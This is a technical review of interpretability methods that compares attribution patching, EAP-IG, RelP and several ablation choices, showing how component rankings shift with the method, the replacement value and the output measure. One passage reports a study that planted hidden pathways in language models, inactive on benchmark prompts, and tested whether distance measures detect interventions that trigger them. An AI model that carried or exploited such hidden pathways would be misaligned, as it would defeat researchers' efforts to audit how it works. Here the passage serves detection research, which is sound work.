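Rios-Sialer and colleagues report agreement between EAP-IG and exact patching in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 36 layers. On prompts that offered a choice such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, both methods pointed to the attention blocks in layers 21 to 24 and the MLP blocks in layers 31 and 35. EAP-IG also peaked at layer 24 on a separate set of prompts with no explicit mention of time. One method's quirks are unlikely to produce the same peak in all these experiments.

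Their broader claim that four methods converge on layers 17 to 35 is weaker evidence because that range covers 19 of the 36 layers. Agreement on a layer also doesn't show which of its heads matter. On the prompts without explicit times, the highest-scoring component had less than about 1% of the total attribution. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call EAP-IG unreliable for identifying individual components here and use it only to narrow the search.

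The two methods also disagree about what the attention blocks do. The gradient scores for layers 19 to 24 were high for denoising and near zero for noising, which would mean that restoring these blocks helps but corrupting them does little harm. Exact patching showed the reverse in layers 21 and 24, where corrupting the block had a much larger effect than restoring it. The methods therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether disabling layer 24's attention would change the model's choices, even though both mark that layer as important.

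### Two gradient methods against each other

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the broadest comparison. It covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, as well as Qwen3-4B. The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same prompt had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36. Agreement was highest in the two Llama models (0.39 to 0.61, depending on the task) and lowest in the Gemma models (0.13 to 0.42). The calculation compared EAP-IG scores with the absolute values of RelP scores. If the EAP-IG scores kept their signs, some of the disagreement may be artificial, because a component with a large negative EAP-IG score would rank near the bottom on EAP-IG even if it ranked near the top on RelP.

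*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23. Two random sets, each with a tenth of the components, would score about 0.05, so the two methods overlap more than chance would predict. But changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, since EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56.

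In two of these studies, pairs of methods had similar Spearman correlations, about 0.6, but very different overlap among their top-ranked components. In Llama-3.1-70B, the overlaps that Pinier and colleagues found correspond to Jaccard indices between 0.82 and 0.90. In the Llama-3.2-3B models, where the Spearman correlation reached 0.61, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45. The studies differ in other ways too. For example, one ranked only heads, while the other ranked heads together with MLP blocks. Still, the rank correlation alone would not have shown which pair of methods agreed about the top-ranked components.

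Much of the disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is about which type of component matters. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit but only 19% of the RelP circuit. An investigator using EAP-IG would conclude that MLP blocks matter most, while RelP would lead them to focus on attention heads. This may partly be because the units differ so much in size. Each MLP block in this model has 9,216 neurons, which all share a single score.

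Even a small change within one method can reorder the top of the ranking. Batra and colleagues looked for the heads that drive particular features inside LLaVA-MORE, a model that answers questions about images. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream that tracks something specific, such as one object being above another. They ran attribution patching twice, taking the slope once on the clean run and once on a run with the image information removed.

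They describe the leading heads as largely consistent. For the three features they show in detail, the two top-three lists shared two heads for "in front of", two for "at the back of" and one for "above". The same head came first in both lists only for "above". This much agreement is enough for finding heads to examine, but it would be a poor basis for naming one head as the main cause.

### Does a ranking describe the task?

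A ranking can also change from one prompt to the next, or be much the same for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both how stable rankings are across prompts, which it calls consistency, and how much they differ between tasks, which it calls specificity.

To measure consistency, it calculated how much of each prompt's circuit also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. With heads and MLP blocks as the components, the median was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. With individual neurons, the medians were 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. Few neurons reach the top 10% on half the prompts, so the task circuits are small. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the top 10% on a single prompt is about 24,000 neurons, but an average EAP-IG task circuit has only 2,242.

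For specificity, the researchers zeroed a task's own circuit and then, separately, the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that zeroing a task's own circuit does about as much damage as zeroing another task's circuit.

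| | EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | RelP, heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Jaccard index, EAP-IG and RelP circuits | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

So heads and MLP blocks gave circuits that were stable across prompts but hardly specific to a task, and neurons gave the opposite. EAP-IG and RelP both lead to this conclusion, which shows that methods can agree on a general claim about circuits while choosing largely different components. The pattern also held when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for the larger components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

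The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is less surprising given what its circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of them and no heads. Zeroing nearly every MLP block will damage performance on almost any task. Because the circuits include so many of the model's MLP blocks, they also overlap heavily across tasks, and about 20 of the 24 blocks in the addition circuit recur in an average circuit for another task. In the Llama and Qwen models, the shared part is closer to half, so the average overlap of 0.56 between tasks depends a good deal on the Gemma models.

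This also complicates a test that seems to favour EAP-IG. Zeroing its circuits of heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy more than zeroing random control sets did. The difference was 56% of the original accuracy, compared with 11% for RelP. Each control was supposed to have as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit, without sharing any of them. But the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B left only about two MLP blocks to choose from, so no such control exists for it. For circuits made of neurons, where plenty remain for a control, the two methods' results were almost the same, at 49% and 50%.

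RelP's gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. The neuron average also doesn't hold for every task. Zeroing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

A further experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It ablated features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions. Ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half the IOI prompts again left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from prompt to prompt. A ranking that keeps only the components most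 prompts share can therefore leave out those that determine the answer.

### Direct attribution against patching

The rankings disagree most for reward models, but the two methods compared there measure different quantities. A reward model turns its final vector into a single score, so each attention or MLP block adds one term to that score. Nadaf compared the size of these terms with the effects of noising, which replaces a block's activations in the run on a preferred reply with those from a rejected reply.

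In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the Spearman correlation was −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. In ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the correlations were −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the blocks with the largest direct contributions were the MLPs in layers 31, 30 and 29, the last three layers. Under noising, the top three were the layer 0 MLP, the layer 1 MLP and the layer 0 attention block, in that order.

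Each correlation comes from a single pair of replies. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork helpfulness applies to the 64 blocks on that pair and doesn't measure how the result would vary across pairs. Nadaf calculated direct attribution for many more replies, and the result was stable. The layer 31 MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs, for each of the three qualities and in both models. The patching results have no comparable check across pairs, partly because patching took about 30 minutes per pair. On the Skywork correctness pair, the leading blocks under noising were attention blocks in layers 11, 9 and 14 instead of the earliest layers.

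Nadaf's explanation for the late MLPs is that parallel paths compensate when one of them changes. That can't be the main reason for the MLP in layer 31, because only a normalisation step and the final scoring come after it, so no later block can compensate. This MLP may add a similar amount to the score for both replies, like component C in the toy model, in which case swapping its activations would change little. Or the patch may have been misaligned, since the two replies are different texts and may differ in length.

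The high scores for the earliest layers also need careful interpretation. In a related experiment on short-term and long-term goals, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found very large patching effects in layer 0, but excluded that layer from their comparison because the effects reflected the different words in the two prompts. Nadaf's pairs differ by whole replies, so the high early-layer scores may also reflect differences in wording.

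The choice of agreement measure also matters. For correctness in ArmoRM, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.0005) and the Spearman correlation was 0.125 (p = 0.33). Only the Pearson correlation would pass as evidence that the methods are related. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme blocks.

### When do methods agree?

Methods seem to agree best when they estimate the same intervention and are only used to identify the few components with the largest effects. The Llama-3.1-70B results and the layer-level results of the temporal-preference study both fit this pattern. Agreement is easier when a few components score far above the rest, because small errors in the scores don't change which ones rank highest. A cut-off at the top 10% is more likely to fall among components with similar scores, where small errors determine which ones are included.

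Methods can disagree even when they estimate the same intervention, as they do in π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model and should not be assumed to carry over to another architecture.

The six papers compare the results of two methods in only 12 models, four of which are two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The papers compare gradient estimates with exact patches in only four of the 12. The studies differ in tasks, components and output measures, so it is hard to say what caused a good or bad match. Llama-3.1-70B is the only model with many more than 8 billion parameters. Its leading heads matched very well, but without another model of that size, we can't tell whether size contributed.

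## Why does the ranking change with the replacement value and the output measure?

Two researchers who each ablate every head in turn can get different rankings if they replace a head's activation with different values or measure the effect on the model's output differently.

### What each replacement deletes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

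$$z_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta_i(x)$ is the difference from that average on prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$, and resample ablation keeps $\mu_i$ but replaces $\delta_i(x)$ with the difference on another prompt. Zero and mean ablation should therefore give similar results when the average is close to zero, but can differ widely otherwise.

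Mean ablation can also delete more than the information that varies. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component uses only the square of that output. The square is always 1, so the sign doesn't affect the answer. Resample ablation gives the head a score of 0 because the square stays at 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the head never produces, so the square drops to 0 and the head looks important.

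Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on a single scale. They studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one attribute. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

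A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes any difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, replacing either value with 4 gives a dose of 0. Replacing the activation with 0 gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far past the value for "false". On the false statement it gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Zeroing this neuron would therefore tend to hurt the model on true statements and help it on false ones.

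In a linear model, these two errors would average out and the neuron would get the same score as under mean ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues found that later components respond almost linearly only between −1 and 1, and the response flattens below −1. With resampling, the size of the intervention should depend on the prompt that supplies the replacement value. A value from another true statement may change very little.

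### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a published result can depend on such details. They list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons |
| What to ablate | Whole components, connections between them, or full paths from input to output |
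| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This percentage rose when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Resample ablation gave lower percentages than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.

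Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit alone scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The test of specific connections at specific positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that the circuit's discoverers would have been much less confident if they had seen such results, and might have included different connections.

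The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Calculating percentages first gives their circuit substantially higher scores. It also gives great weight to prompts on which the full model hardly prefers either name, because the percentage has a tiny denominator, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

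The IOI tests rescore a fixed circuit, so they don't directly show that a ranking would change. A much smaller model, X-Proportion, provides a direct example. It is a two-layer transformer that outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. A tool called Tracr compiled a short program into its weights, with no training, so researchers know exactly how it works.

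One connection in X-Proportion runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only each token's position from this connection. Positions are the same in every text, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and assigns the connection no importance. Zero ablation destroys the information and breaks the model, so the connection looks essential.

Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three fell short. The apparent mistakes came from a mismatch in ablation methods, since all three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit that resample ablation requires, and adapted two of them to score connections, all three ranked the connections perfectly.

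Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain how the model picks the right name.

### Separating lost information from disruption

On that view, each replacement could be right for its own question, but Li and Janson give a reason to think some are worse than others. Their optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation comes from disruption, not from lost information.

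Li and Janson measured the extra damage for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. They also ranked the components by each method and compared the results with those from noising, using prompts with different, random names. They consider noising the best of the earlier measures when suitable prompt pairs exist, because the two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement clashes less with the rest of the run.

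| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method, median component | Rank correlation with noising |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as necessary, resample ablation about six times and mean ablation about three times. Zero ablation would still rank components correctly if it exaggerated their importance by the same factor, but the rank correlations suggest that the factor varies between components. A correlation of 0.907 shows that two reasonable methods largely agree, but it doesn't prove that either ranking is right, because noising is not a ground truth.

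The choice of replacement value also changes how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for better IOI circuits than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found one. Under the other methods they tried, circuits with fewer connections had 84 to 85% less loss. The hand-found circuit therefore looks fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but far from it under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since a careful manual analysis should have found most of the important parts. But this argument works only if the manual circuit is right, and Wang and colleagues had themselves tested it with a particular kind of ablation.

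Optimal ablation doesn't remove all disruption, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because every possible constant may still carry some misleading signal. It also doesn't measure the value of a component's constant output, so component C in the toy model would score 0. Someone who wants to count that value still needs zero ablation and a way to tell whether the damage is more than disruption.

### When the choice of replacement matters

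An experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B shows how much a head's apparent importance can depend on the replacement value. The experiment measured a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which would normally suggest that head 3 drives it. But replacing the head's output with its average (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%.

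Mean ablation may have hidden a real link between head 3 and the feature, because the average came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 sends much the same repetition signal on all of them, mean ablation keeps that signal and the feature stays active. Alternatively, zero ablation may have created a link that doesn't exist. An average over text without repetition would help distinguish the two explanations. The result also covers only one model and one layer, with effect sizes from a single run. When the experimenter ablated head 6, a different feature in the same layer fell by about 30% under both kinds of ablation.

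The choice of replacement value can also matter very little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% when five random heads were zero-ablated. The five heads matter as a group under either method, but this doesn't show that a search using mean ablation would have selected the same five or ranked them in the same order.

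In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a study of grammar in seven models, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion whether they replaced units' values with zeros or averages. Zeroing the 1% of units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences lowered performance by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units. The drop was also larger than for random units when they used averages.

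*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) recomputed a ranking with different replacement values. Its method, CoAx, scores each IOI head in GPT-2 small both in the intact model and after another intervention. With zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian values, CoAx scored between 0.941 and 0.974 on the paper's test, while an ordinary ranking from ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Here, changing how the heads were tested affected the score more than changing the replacement did. Rankings with similar scores can still order the heads somewhat differently.

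Some disagreements come from mistakes in the code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was meant to zero one head at a time in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention block's output after the model had mixed all 12 heads together, so it removed a bit of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task, its scores correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two rankings shared no heads in their top five. An auditor who sees two "zero ablation" rankings disagree this much should check the code before looking for a deeper reason.

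### Activations the model never produces

Much of the disruption probably occurs because later layers receive activations unlike any in training, such as a head output of exactly zero. Huang warns that some of the effects in the corrected ranking may also result from this.

Even when a head's replacement activation comes from a real prompt, it can form an unrealistic combination with the activations of the other heads. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each number is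 realistic by itself.

Such a combination is harmless if whatever makes it unusual has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unusual activation may leave a claim about the final output intact but invalidate a claim about a particular intermediate layer.

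Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can spot misleading interventions by measuring how far an activation lies from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an unusual activation could switch them on. Across about 1.4 million interventions, two common distance measures were poor at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway. They never scored above 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in a task about gendered pronouns. The misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations than the sound ones were.

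The results are better for unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons being active outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred a search from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their check can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range. They also patched the residual stream rather than zeroing individual heads, so the low figures don't show that zero ablation is reliable.

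The ranking can also change with how a prompt is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring one component at a time. One replaces key words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words.

With noise, the MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared central to recalling facts, but this peak in importance almost disappeared with word swaps. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across the settings tested. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word swaps gave sharper results than noise.

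On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the output measure, word swaps detected one of the three main Name Mover Heads, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two heads that respond to a repeated name, while word swaps detected neither. Noise also gave a negative score to head 0.10, which responds less cleanly to repeated names, although earlier evidence suggests that this head helps.

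Word swaps and noise may produce different rankings because noise appears to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap, they attend just as strongly to the name that is now correct. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide the Name Movers brought back the full logit difference after a word swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word swaps wherever possible.

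The ranking also depends on which word the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", the test missed most of the Name Movers. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the test found all three. The two experiments trace different information through the model, because the first changes which name is the answer and the second changes the names themselves.

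### How the output measure changes the ranking

The same intervention can produce different head rankings depending on how its effect on the output is measured. Probability, for example, can't fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect can appear. Head 11.10 normally makes the correct name less likely, so restoring it in a corrupted run should lower that name's probability. But after a word swap, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. The same head was easy to detect when the effect was measured by logit difference.

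When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005. They then missed both negative heads when they measured probability, but still found them using the logit difference. A harsher corruption can therefore hide the components that hold a behaviour back.

Changing the output measure can reverse which token positions appear more important. Zhang and Nanda used noise as the corruption and compared MLP effects at the last word-piece of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" with those at its middle pieces. The last piece had 1.74 times the effect of the middle pieces when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

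Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because it ignores heads that raise the score of every name equally. This helps when studying how the model picks a name, but it is a drawback when studying why the model outputs a name at all, because those heads might be the reason.

Accuracy is a cruder measure because it registers only whether the top choice is right. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy and every head would tie at zero. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, and zeroing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answer. Zeroing any one of the five highest-ranked heads on that task lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang therefore ranked heads by their effect on log-probability, which can change even when accuracy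 is near 0% or 100%.

A measure based on the top choice can also exaggerate a head's importance. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.31. If restoring a head raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the right answer becomes the top choice. The head then appears to have repaired the model, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

*Ghost Heads Across Training* found such heads in OLMo-3-7B. Restoring them often recovered the right answer when the model always chose its top token ("greedy" patching), but barely changed the full probability distribution. The two measures agreed on most components. These ghost heads peaked whenever the training objective changed and faded within each training phase, a pattern that appeared in three model families. After the middle stage of training, the effects were concentrated in a few heads on which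 both measures agreed. A greedy ranking is therefore most suspect for a model that has recently started a new phase of training.

Ghost heads can still matter. If a system always outputs its top token, a head that changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first also changes what the user sees. This doesn't mean that the head supplies most of the model's information about the answer.

### Is one replacement simply correct?

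In an online discussion of Miller and colleagues' paper, *Would you ever really want mean ablation*, one participant argues that if a question is clear enough, there is a correct kind of ablation for answering it. For instance, a researcher who wants to know what it would take to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Another participant agrees, adding that this is what it means for the ablation to determine the task.

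That answer is right, but it doesn't make one replacement correct for every ranking, and it leaves choices open after the researcher has picked a method. Mean ablation still needs a reference set, and the Gemma experiment shows why an average over the test sequences might hide the signal being studied. Resample ablation avoids unrealistic averages but, according to the same discussion, pushes the model towards the answer it would have produced for the other prompt.

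Even when the question is clear, an ablation can measure more than the intended effect. *Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation because its goal is to measure how benchmark performance changes when certain heads are completely removed, including the constant part of their output. But the resulting drop also includes any disruption from the unfamiliar zero value, so the paper treats it only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The paper also reports that the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. That is a practical reason to prefer zero ablation, but a larger difference between groups isn't necessarily more accurate.

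A high score from zero ablation alone is weak support for a claim about how a model uses information in the prompt, because the damage may come from losing a constant or from disruption. Noise is a poor choice when a suitable word swap exists. Mean, resample and optimal ablation are all defensible for such a claim, and none of the experiments above shows that one of them always ranks components correctly.

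Researchers can also require a component to pass two tests. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They first zeroed a set of heads and measured how much of the effect disappeared. They then gave the heads their average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts and measured how closely the model's answer followed the change. A set of heads might pass the first test only because zeroing it disrupts the model, but disruption is less likely to move the answer by the right amount in the right direction.

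Li and colleagues set thresholds of 85% for removal and 70% for recovery, and allowed up to 12 heads. The selected heads met both thresholds in three of the four symbol arrangements, and a single head was enough in one of these. In the fourth, all 12 heads together passed the recovery test at 76% but removed only 66% of the effect.

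## Why do gradient scores depart from the interventions they approximate?

Attribution patching matches the exact patch if the output measure changes at a constant rate between a component's two activations. This rate usually varies, and calculus gives the size of the resulting error.

### A straight line in place of a curve

Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, while the rest of the input stays fixed and later components recompute as usual. A patch moves the activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$. A Taylor expansion splits the effect into three parts:

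$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) \;=\; \nabla M(a)^{\top}\delta \;+\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

The first part, slope times distance, is attribution patching. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope itself changes. $\Phi$ is whatever remains. The error of attribution patching is therefore $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$. (Effects here are the new value minus the old one, so corrupting a helpful component gives a negative number, the opposite of the earlier sign convention.)

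Halving the change in activation, $\delta$, halves the first-order term but divides the second-order term by four, so the gradient estimate is good when $\delta$ is small. But in a patch, $\delta$ is the full difference between the activations on the two prompts, which may be large.

If $M=a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 0, then $\delta=-1$. The slope at $a=1$ is 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of −2, but the true change is −1. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot(-1)^2=1$. Adding this term to the estimate gives exactly −1 because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

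The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ is harder to approximate. It rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves $a$ from 6 to −6, the function falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a true change of about −0.995. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by −12 gives about −0.03. Adding the second-order term, −0.18, brings the estimate only to −0.21. The function is steep only around 0, and its slope and curvature at 6 carry little information about that region.

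Because of a problem known as saturation, attribution patching can rank a component below one with a true effect of −0.05, even when the first component has nearly the largest effect the function allows.

### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points along the path. For the logistic example, slopes at 6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6 average 0.082, which gives an estimate of −0.984. With too few points, the estimate can still be poor. Slopes at 6 and 0 give −1.51, and a single slope at the midpoint gives −3.

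The midpoint works well on gentler curves, and for $a^2$ it gives exactly −1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on learned directions inside models, also finds that estimates using midpoint gradients are close to the true effect at the position where the model gives its answer.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows how much averaging can matter. McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer to track nested brackets, then used attribution patching to predict how mean-ablating each component would change the loss. The correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three of the five copies. Averaging slopes over 32 points raised it above 0.9995 in all five. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, averaging raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.98, though that test covered only six blocks and eight stretches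 of text.

McCann says the near-perfect match follows from the completeness of integrated gradients. If only one component changes, its score must equal the whole effect, apart from the error of using finitely many points. The match confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence about how the model works.

McCann attributes the poor estimates to training, which leaves a model near a minimum of its loss, where slopes are small. That can't be a general rule for trained models, because attribution patching identified almost exactly the right leading heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The output measure probably contributed. The slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is that answer's probability. The bracket models are almost always right, so $p$ is close to 1 and the slope is close to 0, whereas the slope of a logit difference doesn't shrink as $p$ approaches 1.

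Moving one component at a time also takes a lot of compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that averaging gradients over ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching every head exactly takes only about 1,024 forward passes, so here the approximation uses more compute than exact patching.

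EAP-IG avoids this extra computation by changing all activations together. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for flat starting points, where a single gradient underestimates an important connection. But each score depends on how the other activations change along the path, so EAP-IG can correct for this saturation and still disagree with patches made one at a time.

### How attribution patching misses important components

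In 2024, Kramár and colleagues described two ways attribution patching gives low scores to components with large effects. Their method, AtP*, includes a fix for each.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key from each position it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score, the same curve as in the example above.

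If a token has an attention weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 6.9 while the others stay the same, the weight rises to about 0.5. The initial gradient predicts a rise of only 0.007. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the general rule that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimated ranks with the true ranks in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country. For many of the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low, patching greatly changed the attention weights. AtP* computes the new weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

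Gradient scores can also be far off when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. If it understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.9, nearly double the true value, but checking the highest scores with exact patches would expose this overestimate.

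To break up such cancellations, AtP* recomputes the estimates with the gradient through one layer's output set to zero, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute values. In Pythia-12B, this recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. This correction needs an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on others.

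AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list. They compare subsets that contain a given component with subsets that don't, and use the difference to bound how large an effect the component could have, at a chosen confidence level. The comparison assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together.

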